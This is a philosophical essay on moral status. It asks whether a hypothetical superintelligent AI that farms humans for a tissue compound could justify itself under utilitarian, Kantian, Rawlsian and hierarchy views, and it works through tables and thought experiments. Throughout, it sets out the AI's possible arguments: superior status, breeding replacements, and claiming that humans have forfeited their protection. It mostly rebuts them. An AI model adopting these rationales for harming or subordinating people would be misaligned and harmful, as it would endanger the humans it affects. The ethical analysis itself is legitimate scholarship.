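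Digital minds might also feel pleasures beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. An engineer designing a digital mind would not have to copy that imbalance. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, high well-being would be even easier to engineer, because a mind might want nothing more than for somebody to press a particular red button once.

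Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to conclude that people should hand over all their resources to digital super-beneficiaries, and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They don't endorse this, and instead propose giving 99.99% of resources to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would have made the world so much richer.

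This compromise divides up resources, which are different from human bodies. If a government paid every human and every digital mind an equal basic income, and the digital minds multiplied quickly, each payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. People would then starve without anyone having farmed them. So the AI might have a strong claim to the Earth's electricity but no right to the compound in the woman's tissue. The compromise also suggests that an AI with plenty of other resources would give up very little by leaving the people in the settlement alone.

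*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish the possibility that one digital mind might outweigh a human from the possibility that a great many might do so collectively. The difference matters for the farm. If a hundred million copies of the AI each gained one pleasant minute from the woman's death, they would together gain about 190 years, far more than she would lose. But each copy would have far less at stake than she does, and many people would deny that any number of pleasant minutes could justify killing her.

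Korsgaard rejects this calculation. She thinks that everything good is good for someone, and that it makes no sense to add up goods apart from the individuals who enjoy them. If Jack loses a pleasure so that Jill can have a greater one, this is worse for Jack and better for Jill, but "there is no one for whom it is better" overall. On her view, a monster's gain, however large, therefore cannot cancel out a victim's loss.

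This conflicts with a common judgment, since most people would save two strangers rather than one and say that they had done more good. Korsgaard replies that saying so may still make sense when nobody is worse off as a result. A doctor with one dose of painkiller can give it to the patient in most pain, but cannot take it from a patient who already has it and say that the world is better overall. Similarly, the AI might have first claim on spare electricity, but its gain could not make up for the woman's death.

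In an earlier lecture, *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) noted that utilitarians have many arguments that sacrificing a person against his will could never really do the most good. They may be right about ordinary cases, in which people resist or lose trust in each other. But if a utility monster gained enough from the sacrifice, its gain would outweigh those harms too.

### Status that rises with capacity

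A being could also outweigh humans morally if its welfare counted for more than the same amount of human welfare. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a theory that allows for such beings.

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan rejects what he calls *unitarianism*, the view that all beings who matter have the same status, and defends *hierarchy*. He argues that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, and that unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of them to count for more. His book on the subject includes the capacities for well-being and agency among these features. On his view, people outrank dogs, dogs outrank fish, and a superior being might outrank people.

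Kagan's main argument is about fairness, which many people think requires helping the worst off first. If mice are much worse off than people, and their claims are equally strong, people should apparently put nearly all their efforts into helping mice. Kagan finds this unacceptable and concludes that mice have weaker claims. Brouwer and van der Deijl deny that unitarianism demands too much. The argument looks different to humans when they are the worse off. An AI with a magnificent life would have to devote itself to the people in the settlement if unitarianism were true, but it could use hierarchy as an excuse not to.

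Kagan calls the possibility of superior beings humbling but not unacceptable. One of his reasons, according to Jeff Sebo's (2019) review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, is that such beings would still have strong duties to us. Brouwer and van der Deijl are convinced by Kagan's answer to the worry that superior beings might enslave us. Kagan's opinion of modern farming also suggests that higher status would not justify farming us. He ranks cows well below people and still calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". But he admits that his theory is not yet detailed enough to prove this. The comparison is also limited because the AI's farm is much gentler than a battery shed.

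Kagan thinks that, in practice, morality should recognise only about half a dozen levels of status, because people would make too many mistakes with more. All ordinary adults would then share one level, despite their different abilities. This protects human equality only if those who apply the rules have human limitations. An AI that could measure minds precisely might not need such broad levels, and might rank the people in its settlement individually.

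Sebo is a unitarian and doubts the intuitions behind hierarchy. He points out that people underestimate animals' happiness and independence, and that they would have to change almost everything about how they live if animals had a higher status. Kagan could advise people to round up their estimates to correct for this, but Sebo replies that the same bias would affect how far they rounded.

### One farm under three theories

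An example with invented figures shows where the theories disagree. Suppose the AI kills a thousand people at age thirty, each of whom would otherwise have had fifty more good years. Assume the deaths cause no fear or grief, and leave aside any people the AI breeds to replace the dead. If one unit is the welfare in one good year of human life, the victims lose 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 units.

The AI's gain from farming differs across three cases. The compound is worth 40,000 units to the AI in the first case and 60,000 in the second. In the third, it is also worth 60,000, but the AI could make a substitute worth 59,000 in a laboratory, so farming adds only 1,000.

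A utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal interests compares the AI's gain directly with the humans' loss and decides by which is larger. Kagan-style weighting first multiplies each by the status of the being concerned, here 1 for a human and 2 for the AI. Regan does not compare the gain with the loss.

| Case | Equal consideration | Kagan-style weighting | Regan's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 40,000 | Wrong: 40,000 is less than 50,000 | Permissible: 80,000 is more than 50,000 | Wrong |
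| Gain of 60,000 | Permissible: 60,000 is more than 50,000 | Permissible: 120,000 is more than 50,000 | Wrong |
| Gain of 60,000, with a substitute worth 59,000 | Wrong: 1,000 is less than 50,000 | Wrong: 2,000 is less than 50,000 | Wrong |

The AI's higher status changes the verdict only in the first case, where a status more than 1.25 times a human's would justify the farm. Once there is a good substitute, the AI's status would have to be more than 50 times a human's. So an AI that relies on either of the first two theories should look for a substitute before appealing to its superior mind. The same applies to people who can eat well without meat.

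Kagan's full theory would probably also protect humans more than the middle column does. According to Sebo, Kagan thinks that people who believe in rights should accept rights that can be overridden only when enough is at stake, with a higher threshold for beings of higher status. Suppose that a human's right to life can be overridden only when the weighted gain is at least a thousand times the loss, which is close to the figure McMahan invented for killing one person to save others. The AI would then need a weighted gain of 50 million units, or 25 million before weighting, and the farm would be wrong in all three cases.

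### Breeding a replacement

The AI can answer these figures by pointing out that it breeds people as well as killing them. If it replaces each person it kills at thirty with a new and equally happy one, the amount of happiness in the settlement stays the same. The people there would also never have existed without the farm, and most would presumably say that thirty good years are better than none.

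Nozick tests this reasoning on a couple who already have as many children as the law allows. They offer to have one more and kill it for food when it is three, or twenty-three. The child's short life may be better than no life, but Nozick insists that a person, once alive, has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. Nozick thinks animals may have weaker claims of the same kind.

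Singer finds it harder to rule out replacement. Korsgaard describes a dialogue he wrote in which his daughter protests that their dog, Max, would lose everything by dying, and he replies that they could breed another dog to have good experiences in Max's place. Singer thinks people are different because they are aware of their own lives and want them to continue. Korsgaard objects that if a person is only a place where experiences happen, then hopes and fulfilled plans are just more experiences, which a replacement can have too. If a woman's death is bad in a way that a new baby cannot make up for, it must be bad *for her*, and Korsgaard doubts that a utilitarian can say this.

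Singer's answer also makes replaceability depend partly on intellect. If awareness of their own lives makes humans, but not dogs, irreplaceable, an AI with plans for the next ten thousand years might argue that only its own kind of awareness makes a being irreplaceable. Regan and Korsgaard avoid this problem because, on their views, each individual has a claim that another's happiness cannot satisfy.

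### Adding compassion to sentience

Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, worries that a superintelligence might be far more sentient than humans. If moral status depends only on sentience, he argues, such a being could excuse enslaving or exterminating humans whenever its vital interests conflicted with theirs, and it would decide for itself which conflicts were vital.

This is slightly unfair to Singer, whose principle does not let higher beings treat lower ones as they like. An AI that could feel a thousand times more pain than the woman would still have to give her pain its full weight. But the worry is reasonable, because if the AI had enough to gain, its gain could outweigh her suffering, as with Nozick's utility monster.

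Braus proposes that a being's moral status should depend on how much it can suffer and how reliably its existence reduces suffering overall. Honeybees and mosquitoes probably have similar feelings, but bees pollinate the plants that feed many animals, while mosquitoes spread disease. If people had to harm one or the other, Braus thinks they should spare the bees. A being that causes enough suffering can have a negative status, which may justify others in confining or killing it. An AI that caused needless suffering would therefore lose status, however sentient it was, and people could justifiably shut it down.

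The proposal protects humans well from a cruel AI but poorly from a kind one. Braus imagines "angels", who can suffer only as much as humans but are far better at relieving suffering, and he accepts that they would take priority over humans in any vital conflict. If the AI had ended malaria and prevented famines, and needed the compound to continue, it would have a stronger claim to the woman's body than a selfish AI would. Braus counts frustrated wishes and loss of control over one's life as suffering, so even a painless killing would count against the AI. But a few thousand killings would count for little compared with the end of malaria.

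Humans could also lose a great deal of moral status. Braus says that in a crowded lifeboat it would be justifiable to sacrifice a violent psychopath before a guide dog, and that people who knowingly support factory farming lower their own status. That description fits a large part of humanity, and an AI could use it to argue that humans have forfeited their protection.

Braus has two replies. He wants people to judge individuals by what they do rather than by their group, so the woman would not lose status because her ancestors ate beef. He also holds that any action against harmful people must cause as little suffering as possible. That principle might justify closing their slaughterhouses but would hardly justify breeding their descendants for slaughter.

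A deeper difficulty is that reducing suffering makes something useful to others, whereas having moral status means mattering for one's own sake. A water filter prevents a great deal of suffering but has no moral status. Braus answers that consequentialists always work out a being's status from the consequences of how it is treated, and that sentience itself counts for that reason. But whether a being's own pain matters is still a separate question from whether its survival helps others. Braus points out that people in a lifeboat would keep a doctor alive longer than a farmer. They might be right to, since they may need a doctor, but the farmer's toothache would still matter no less than the doctor's.

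## Whether equal rights can rest on a threshold

People who argue that human reason makes it wrong for the AI to farm us usually assume that moral status has a single threshold, with cattle below it and all persons equal above it. Agar accepts this threshold but expects another above it. Kagan thinks that status keeps rising with capacity, so any thresholds are a practical convenience. If either is right, the woman in the settlement could have reason and free will and still rank below the AI.

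Her argument requires that everyone above the threshold has the same protection, and that no higher threshold gives some beings more. It doesn't require cattle to fall below the threshold.

### Points inside a circle

Many people think a dolphin matters more than a mouse because it has greater mental capacities, but they don't think an adult matters more than a young child for the same reason. It seems arbitrary for such differences to affect moral status below the threshold but not above it. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer discuss this as the *variations objection* in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. The AI could ask the woman why her greater capacities raise her above a cow if the AI's greater capacities do not raise it above her.

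Rawls's answer relies on the idea of a *range property*, which a thing has if it falls anywhere within a range. His example, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, is being inside a circle. A point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge. Rawls thought people can likewise differ greatly in the capacities that make them persons and still be equally persons.

This shows that equality among people of different abilities is coherent, but not that it is right. Points inside a circle differ in their distance from the centre, and in darts that distance matters. Rawls also needs a reason for caring whether people are in the range but not where in it they are.

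The philosopher Ian Carter thinks the reason is respect. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report, he thinks that respecting persons means treating them as opaque and attending "only to their outward features as agents", without measuring the abilities behind them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask readers to imagine having to pass a test of their sense of justice before they could vote. Almost everyone would pass, but having to take it would still be an insult.

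On this view, the AI fails to respect the woman if it bases her treatment on how her mind compares with its own, even if the comparison is accurate. It may not be able to help noticing how slowly she thinks, but it can still treat her without regard to that, just as a doctor who can't help noticing a dinner guest's symptoms can keep them out of the conversation.

Somebody has to assess a being's capacities at least once, though, to find out whether it is owed this respect. People feel no need to treat a cow as opaque, because they have already decided that it is not a person, and the AI could say that it has assessed the woman in the same way. Carter explains why persons should not rank one another, but his argument can't establish that a being far above us must count us as persons. To establish that, Rawls has to say which capacities define the range and why they matter.

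### The two moral powers

Rawls describes two moral powers. A person with the first, the capacity for a sense of justice, can understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and normally wants to act on them. The second, the capacity for a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "nothing beyond the essential minimum is required" for equal justice.

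He chose them because a society run on fair terms needs members who have them. Others couldn't rely on a member who lacked a sense of justice to keep to the terms, and a member with no conception of the good would have nothing to gain by joining. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a threshold is principled if crossing it makes a difference to whatever justifies the status. For example, a height limit on a fairground ride is principled if the safety bar can't hold anyone shorter, but it gives no reason to offer the tallest passengers a better seat.

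Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that a machine without feelings could be a person, since neither power seems to require them. Understanding and applying principles of justice are intellectual tasks. Acting *from* the principles, and not merely in line with them, sounds more like it needs an inner life. But Rawls made that distinction because he was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only until the balance of power shifts in their favour, so the reliability of the commitment is what matters here. Researchers could test an AI's commitment by simulating votes in which it was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

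Howells-Whitaker and Lazar illustrate the second power, the capacity for a conception of the good, with an artist who is devoted to the work and does not care about being happy. The artist has a conception of the good, although feelings play no part in it, and an AI might similarly devote itself to science or to helping the needy. A sceptic will object that nothing can be good for a being that feels nothing, any more than showing a profit is good for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that, for Rawls, citizens have claims because they set their own ends, and how strongly they feel about those ends does not affect the weight of the claims.

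They also argue directly against requiring sentience. Suppose an AI that already has both moral powers gains, through an upgrade, as much feeling as a shrimp. If only sentient beings could be persons, this small gain would raise it from the moral status of a chair to that of a full citizen, which seems disproportionate. This is a good argument, but it can also be used against Rawls's own threshold. An AI that lacked only the last bit of a sense of justice would also become a full citizen by gaining very little.

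Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think today's AI systems have the two powers, partly because the systems behave too inconsistently, however well they reason about ethics. But they think it may soon be possible to design systems that have both.

### Persons of very unequal ability

If the AI and the woman both have the two powers, they are equals on this account, whatever else the AI can do. Rawls allowed that someone with a special gift for applying principles of justice might be better suited to certain offices, but he thought this person would have no greater claims on society than anyone else. Similarly, the AI might make an excellent judge, but that would not entitle it to farm humans.

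Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe a society in which artificial persons follow the rules and help produce the wealth, but humans refuse them any share because artificial persons lack feelings. These terms amount to "we get everything, you get nothing", which nobody could offer to an equal. The AI on the farm offers the woman the same terms, except that the AI gets everything and the human gets nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also consider ranking persons by how sentient they are, but reject this as a caste system, and remark that humans would lose their place at the top if somebody built a more sentient AI. Ranking persons by intelligence would also create a caste system.

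Great inequality causes more trouble for another part of Rawls's theory. He thought that fair cooperation is possible and necessary only under certain conditions. One is that people are similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest. An AI that could copy itself, live indefinitely and run on electricity might not meet that condition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city, and wonder whether artificial persons would need to cooperate with humans at all.

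They think beings with the two powers have valid claims, even if human and AI claims differ in content and society has to change a great deal to accommodate both. They do not infer that anyone would stop being a person. So the woman keeps her claims, though the AI may have no selfish motive for honouring them. Someone who treats Rawls's conditions as limits on when justice applies will disagree and end up with Hume's view that we owe no justice to the powerless.

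An AI that abandons fair terms once it is strong enough to ignore them is the sort of citizen Rawls worried about. It may lack a sense of justice, in which case it is not a person by his standard, or it may have one and fail to act on it, as an embezzler does. Neither failing gives it a right to the woman's body.

The AI has a better reply, which is that if the line marks the ability to take part in one kind of society, other kinds might have lines of their own. Suppose that superior beings settle their affairs in millionths of a second, using arguments no human could follow. Humans could not be members of that society, just as cattle cannot be members of ours. But the woman could still take part in a slower society with the same beings, and they would have to explain why they need not form one with her. A farmer does not have to give a cow a similar explanation, because a cow could not join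 a society however slow it was.

### Strong and weak thresholds

Even if all humans are above one threshold for moral status, there may be a higher one. Agar uses the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a *strong threshold*, no improvement in the relevant capacities affects moral status, whereas beyond a *weak threshold*, moderate improvements have no effect but larger ones might. Buchanan's assumption that all persons are equal, however able they are, implies a strong threshold.

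Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes at a language school. A test places each new student of Spanish in the introductory, intermediate or advanced class. Some intermediate students barely avoided the introductory class, and others just missed the advanced one. These differences don't change which class they are in, but a bigger difference would. If human persons vary in ability only as much as the intermediate students do, they are all equal, but there may still be a class above them.

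We therefore can't tell from human equality which sort of threshold we have crossed, and the woman can't argue that nobody outranks her simply because no human does.

But the school has a reason for each division between classes. Students learn badly alongside people who are far ahead of them or far behind, and a school with more teachers might reasonably have five classes. A second threshold in moral status would need a reason too. Adding an advanced class also doesn't move the intermediate students down or give anyone a right to take their textbooks.

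### Whether the respect view implies a second line

DeGrazia thinks that people who base moral status on respect for persons should expect a second threshold above personhood. He imagines a population of genetically enhanced people in 2145. They typically speak ten or twelve languages, and their moral judgement is as good in a crisis as when they have time to think. They act against their better judgement so rarely that they consider it a psychological disorder. They see themselves as reliable moral agents and ordinary people as haphazard ones. DeGrazia claims that they would be about as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals.

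Wilson (2012) points out in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* that this comparison presupposes that persons are not equal, contrary to Buchanan's assumption. Buchanan answered that crossing the first threshold changes how others must treat a being. They have to reason with it instead of handling it like an object, they need a special justification for coercing it, and they may hold it responsible for what it does. He could not see how having more of the same capacity could have comparably important consequences.

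Buchanan seems to be right about these beings. People who were perfectly reliable might need no contracts or courts among themselves, which would be a real difference. But reliability already varies among humans. When a club has a careless treasurer, the members check his accounts and perhaps give the job to somebody else, but they don't think he has a weaker right not to be harmed.

DeGrazia is unsure whether the enhanced people would have a higher status, but he argues that people who draw a line in status between animals and persons would struggle to rule that out. He tentatively prefers to do without levels of status and let differences in beings' interests justify differences in treatment.

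Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, makes a stronger claim, that the respect view is committed in principle to giving post-persons a higher status than ours. Terrill grants Buchanan that no status is higher than full moral status, and then argues roughly as follows:

1. Beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status, and beings with only rudimentary ones have partial moral status.
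2. Post-persons would have sophisticated capacities.
3. If there were post-persons, ordinary persons would have only rudimentary capacities.
4. So post-persons would have full moral status and ordinary persons would have partial moral status.

On this argument, human beings never had full moral status, and believed they did only because they had not met anyone better.

Buchanan has no reason to accept step 3. The ability to give and heed reasons is not relative, so people keep it even when others reason better. Only the label "rudimentary" can be relative, as the best chess player in a village may look like a beginner at a world championship. Terrill also defines post-persons as beings with a higher status than persons, so anyone who grants that they could exist has granted that Buchanan is wrong. Terrill anticipates this complaint and answers that the respect view is committed on principle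 to placing a higher value on such beings, but that is the claim in dispute.

Terrill compares denying post-persons their higher status to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she did not know basic arithmetic. But people can admire her mathematics without thinking she has a stronger right to life than her neighbours. Terrill's practical advice is more persuasive than this analogy. If humans might one day have only partial moral status, they would do well to strengthen protections for beings that have only partial status now.

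### Arbitrary lines and vague ones

The dispute so far has been about what happens above the first threshold, but another objection concerns where that threshold is. Suppose a certain degree of reasoning ability gives a being full moral status. A being with very slightly less ability is almost exactly like it but has far weaker protection, and it is hard to see what could justify the difference. Floris and Timmer call this the *arbitrariness objection*. It applies even if everyone agrees on which capacity matters.

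Rawls, Buchanan, Carter and Christiano have all replied that the line is only vague. There is no exact height at which people become tall, but basketball players are often tall and toddlers are not. In the same way, some beings clearly have enough reason to be persons, others clearly do not, and some in between have no definite status.

Floris and Timmer think this confuses two problems. A line is *vague* if at some degrees it is indeterminate whether a being has crossed it, even for somebody who knows all the facts. It is *arbitrary* if nobody can adequately justify putting it at one level rather than another. If a line is merely vague, people can treat borderline beings as though they were above it, to be safe, without changing the theory. If the line is arbitrary, this precaution is not enough, because the theory still gives great importance to a line that nobody can adequately justify.

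One of their two reasons for thinking that vagueness does not solve the problem is that the vague area must itself begin and end somewhere, so the question of why it begins exactly there comes back. But a vague area need not have exact boundaries. There is no exact height at which people stop being clearly tall and become borderline cases, yet most people are not borderline cases.

Their other reason is that vagueness is tolerable only when little depends on it. Parents can tell children to play outside until it gets dark without saying when that is, but whether someone may kill a being for food is a much more serious matter. This reason is more convincing, though people sometimes rely on vague lines even when lives are at stake. In many countries, people may legally defend themselves with reasonable force, and nobody can say exactly how much force is reasonable.

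A defender of the line might look for a property that does not come in degrees, such as being frozen, which water either is or isn't even though its temperature varies. Floris and Timmer answer that physics explains why water freezes at one temperature and not another, and that an exam has a pass mark because somebody set one. Neither kind of explanation works for personhood, because no known law of nature determines how much reasoning ability makes a person, and a line people agreed on would be open to their prejudices. Rawls's circle doesn't help, since somebody still has to decide how big to draw it.

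### A smaller step at the line

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status can't do without thresholds and can't justify their exact position. They therefore propose to make less depend on them. Their *moderate discontinuity view* consists of two claims:

- Moral status rises only moderately between beings just below a threshold and beings just above it.
- Any large difference in status between beings on opposite sides depends on how far they are from the threshold.

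They illustrate this with a mouse, a dolphin, a three-year-old child and an adult. Suppose the threshold is at degree 5 of some capacity, with the dolphin at 4 and the child at 6. On the usual view, the child's interests count for far more than the dolphin's because only the child is above the threshold. But nobody can explain why the threshold is at 5 and not at 4, so excluding the dolphin is arbitrary, and the child's interests should count for only somewhat more, perhaps up to twice as much.

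This creates a dilemma for people who believe both that all persons are equal and that persons have a much higher status than animals. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult can't have a much higher status than the dolphin either. The adult could have a much higher status than the dolphin only by being far above the line, but then the adult would also outrank the child. Hardly anyone will accept that, so Floris and Timmer reject the claim that persons have a much higher status than animals.

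That conclusion is broader than the argument supports. The argument works best for dolphins and great apes, which are close to the line. Under the second claim, a being far below the line can have a much lower status than those above it, so one could consistently hold that all persons are equal and that each matters much more than a mouse. A cattle farmer will say that cows are more like mice than like dolphins in this respect. He would need evidence about cows' minds to show this, and could no longer rely only on the fact that cows are below the line.

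### A being far above the line

Floris and Timmer write about animals, but their scale can easily include the AI. The table puts it at degree 1,000 and compares three ways status might depend on capacity. In the first status column, the figures for the dolphin and the child come from Floris and Timmer. All other status figures are invented to fit the relationships they describe between capacity and status.

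| Being | Degree of capacity | Status: large step, then flat | Status: small step, then flat | Status: small step, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Child of three | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| AI | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 1,001 |

If status takes a small step and then stays flat, the AI and the woman each count for one and a half times as much as a dolphin. If it keeps rising, an adult counts for nearly three times as much as a dolphin, but the AI counts for 91 times as much as an adult. Only the large step fits the usual belief that people far outrank dolphins and that nobody outranks people, but it also makes status depend most on an arbitrary line.

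People could instead suppose that moral status rises steeply up to adult humans and then levels off. McMahan could again suspect them of self-interest.

If status kept rising, a newer model would also rank above the AI. The AI could avoid this by claiming a second threshold at its own level. But on the moderate discontinuity view, beings just below that threshold would have to count for nearly as much as the AI does.

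The small step suits the woman best, but equality alone does not protect her. In Nozick's hierarchy, beings with status 3 are all equal, yet one may still be sacrificed for others at the same level. The gap between persons and dolphins could be small because dolphins matter more than people think, or because persons matter less. If persons matter less, the AI and the woman might be equals with weak rights, and either could be sacrificed for a large enough benefit. The cases that Floris and Timmer discuss suggest that they want to raise the status of animals. They say, for example, that entertainment and modest medical improvements cannot justify harming dolphins or apes.

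### Whether any degree of reason is enough

Some philosophers avoid having to choose a threshold by saying that any amount of the relevant capacity is enough. Kagan thinks that a being with any autonomy should have rights of some strength, and Floris and Timmer suggest that Buchanan's view of accountability could be read in a similar way. The rationale is that people can respect a being's choices whenever it makes any, and only then.

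Floris and Timmer object that autonomy itself depends on capacities that come in degrees, such as memory and understanding. Someone must still decide how much of each a being needs to have any autonomy, and no theory settles this the way physics settles when water freezes. Floris and Timmer may be right, but this matters little to the woman, who is well above the point at which autonomy begins and has more to fear from what happens higher up the scale.

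An "any-degree" view protects her equality with the AI only if all beings with any of the capacity have the same status. Kagan allows rights to grow stronger as autonomy increases, which favours the AI. Floris and Timmer also describe a view on which status keeps rising with the capacity, but more and more slowly. On that view the AI would outrank her, but perhaps only slightly.

They cite a creature invented by the philosopher Richard Arneson as an objection to the flat version. It has very little brain power and makes only three decisions in its life, one every ten years, each time to have lunch. If any capacity to choose were enough for equal moral status, this creature would be the equal of every human adult, which many people would find absurd.

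It is less absurd if the question is only whether others may farm the creature. Nobody has to give it a vote or a university place. Killing it for food before its second lunch would defeat two of the three aims it would ever have had, and it doesn't seem ridiculous to say that it had a right against this. The woman could therefore claim that status is flat for the right not to be farmed, and leave open whether the AI has stronger claims of other kinds.

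But if three decisions about lunch are enough for that right, a cow that chooses where to graze every day probably has it too. To exclude the cow, a farmer must appeal to reason in Kant's more demanding sense, and he then has to defend his choice of capacity rather than his choice of degree.

### What would settle the dispute

A sudden natural change between animals and persons would be the strongest support for the usual picture. Floris and Timmer consider the possibility that simpler capacities "click" together in certain combinations to produce a new one. They find this more plausible for consciousness than for rational agency, and know of no theory that explains how it could happen for rational agency. Deutsch's theory that a mind either can create explanations or cannot might be a candidate. If he is right, the line is no more arbitrary than the freezing point of water. Psychologists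 could look for such a jump in apes and in children of different ages, and computer scientists could do the same in AI systems at different stages of training. If the ability to weigh reasons turned out to grow gradually in all of them, a large step in moral status would be much harder to defend.

Finding one jump would not rule out a second, just as water both freezes and boils. Nor would it show that either jump matters morally. Buchanan can point to accountability to justify the first threshold. To justify a second, the AI would have to name something similarly important that superior beings can do together and that humans cannot join in, even slowly. It would then have to explain why this cancels the claims the woman can already make.

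## Humans who lack the capacity, and the appeal to being human

Suppose the woman persuades the AI. It accepts that reason and free will are enough to give someone a right not to be farmed, and it lets every adult who has them leave the settlement. It keeps the newborn babies, who cannot weigh reasons yet, and a few people whose cognitive disabilities are so severe that they never will. It also begins to breed humans who will never develop reason. All of them produce the compound as well as the adults who left.

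The AI has not contradicted anything it conceded. The woman claimed only that reason is sufficient for the right, which leaves open whether these humans have the right on some other ground. But someone who thinks that reason and free will are the only ground cannot say that the new farm violates the rights of anyone on it. That includes anyone who defends cattle farming by saying that a being without reason has no right against being farmed.

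### The argument from marginal cases

Defenders of animals have pressed farmers on this point for decades. Their argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls the *argument from marginal cases*, runs as follows when the capacity in question is reason:

1. If a lack of reason justifies people in denying moral status to cattle, it also justifies them in denying it to humans who have no more reason than cattle.
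2. People are not justified in denying moral status to those humans.
3. So a lack of reason does not justify people in denying moral status to cattle.

The argument works equally well against speech, autonomy and almost every other capacity that people have used to exclude animals. The one exception is the property of being human, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people in recent times have been willing to claim that this matters morally in itself.

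Faunalytics' *Species Overlap* reports that the philosopher Oscar Horta objects to the name "argument from marginal cases" because he thinks it is never appropriate to call a human being "marginal". *The argument from species overlap*, by the organisation Animal Ethics (unconnected with Burgess-Jackson's blog), uses a different name and extends the argument to relationships, since some humans also lack special ties to others.

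The AI can accept step 1 and reject step 2. It believes that a lack of reason justifies farming cattle, so by step 1 it concludes that a lack of reason justifies farming these humans too. To resist that conclusion, people have to defend step 2 on grounds other than the capacity to reason.

McMahan compares chimpanzees with humans who are conscious but whose mental capacities, and whose potential from birth, are no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people think it is permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, and some think it is required. Yet nobody suggests killing one of these humans for the same purpose, even to save several people and even if the chimpanzee has the better mind. Few would even let one of these humans die so that their organs could be used. In McMahan's view, nobody has yet shown how to reconcile these beliefs.

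McMahan admits that comparing disabled humans with animals is painful for families and might lead to worse treatment of people who have already suffered much neglect and cruelty. The philosophers who introduced the comparison wanted to help animals, and they took the high status of disabled humans for granted. He thinks that anyone who campaigns for the rights of these humans should, to be consistent, accept the inconvenience of being vegetarian.

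His earlier essay *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) sets out three ways to treat these humans and animals consistently, insofar as treatment depends on a being's own psychology. People could treat these humans as they have traditionally treated animals, treat animals as they have traditionally treated these humans, or move their treatment of both towards the middle. McMahan thinks only the last is reasonable. He suggests that people could keep their present beliefs about causing these humans pain but greatly revise their beliefs about causing animals pain. An AI that took this advice would be careful not to hurt anyone on the new farm, but it might still think that killing them needed less justification than killing the woman.

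McMahan also connects the status of these humans with that of supra-persons. If supra-persons would not outrank ordinary people, then a huge gap in mental capacity need not affect status, which supports the view that severely disabled humans are everyone's equals. But supra-persons would then rank no higher than humans with the mind of a chimpanzee, although the mental gap between them would be more than twice as wide as that between ordinary people and chimpanzees. Readers who find this unbelievable have some reason to agree with the AI that status depends on psychological capacity.

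### Potential

There are at least four ways to protect some or all of the humans on the new farm without also protecting cattle. They cover different people:

| What gives a human the right | Healthy newborn | Adult born with a severe cognitive disability | Adult who has lost reason to dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The potential to develop reason | Yes | No | Only if past reason also counts |
| Belonging to a rational kind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
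| Having the genes for moral agency | Yes | Almost always | Almost always |
| Being someone's child | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most familiar argument appeals to potential. A newborn will normally develop the ability to reason and a calf will not, so killing the newborn seems to destroy something that killing the calf does not.

The usual objection, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that people do not have rights just because they might later qualify for them. For example, a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Jaworska and Tannenbaum see some room for a reply. People give music scholarships to children who could become great musicians, and they educate children to vote long before they are allowed to. A child would have a real complaint if nobody prepared her for adult life. Perhaps, then, adults hold a child's future in trust, and killing her would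 breach that trust.

An AI that already respects reasoning adults would have some reason to accept this, because every adult it released was once a baby. But it could then stop using ordinary babies and use only the humans it has bred never to develop reason, who have no such potential.

Very advanced technology also makes potential hard to define. If the AI could gradually rebuild a calf's brain until the calf could reason, the calf would seem to have that potential too. The AI might also be able to turn the woman into a superior being. If potential counted for as much as capacity, she would already have whatever status the AI has. The AI could answer that only potential a being can realise without special help should count, but a baby also needs help to learn to reason.

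### Belonging to a rational kind

In *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity* (2008), an essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics, Patrick Lee and Robert George argue that every human being has the natural capacity to reason and choose freely, including those who cannot immediately exercise it. They think that being a person depends on what kind of being one is, so human beings cannot lose the dignity of a person as long as they exist. They reject the view that full moral worth requires some further characteristic, such as a capacity for self-consciousness that one can use immediately.

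The distinction between having a capacity and exercising it at a given moment has some merit. A patient under anaesthetic cannot reason, but nobody thinks a surgeon may therefore take her kidneys. However, she will be able to reason when she wakes. It is much less clear what it means to say that a man has the capacity to reason if nothing could ever enable him to use it.

Lee and George answer that he has a rational nature because he is human. Jaworska and Tannenbaum raise a difficulty for such views. If a kind includes only beings who can come to reason, it leaves out many of the humans the view was meant to protect. If it also includes beings who never can, membership depends on something like parentage or DNA, and it is hard to see why that should confer a status based on other members' abilities.

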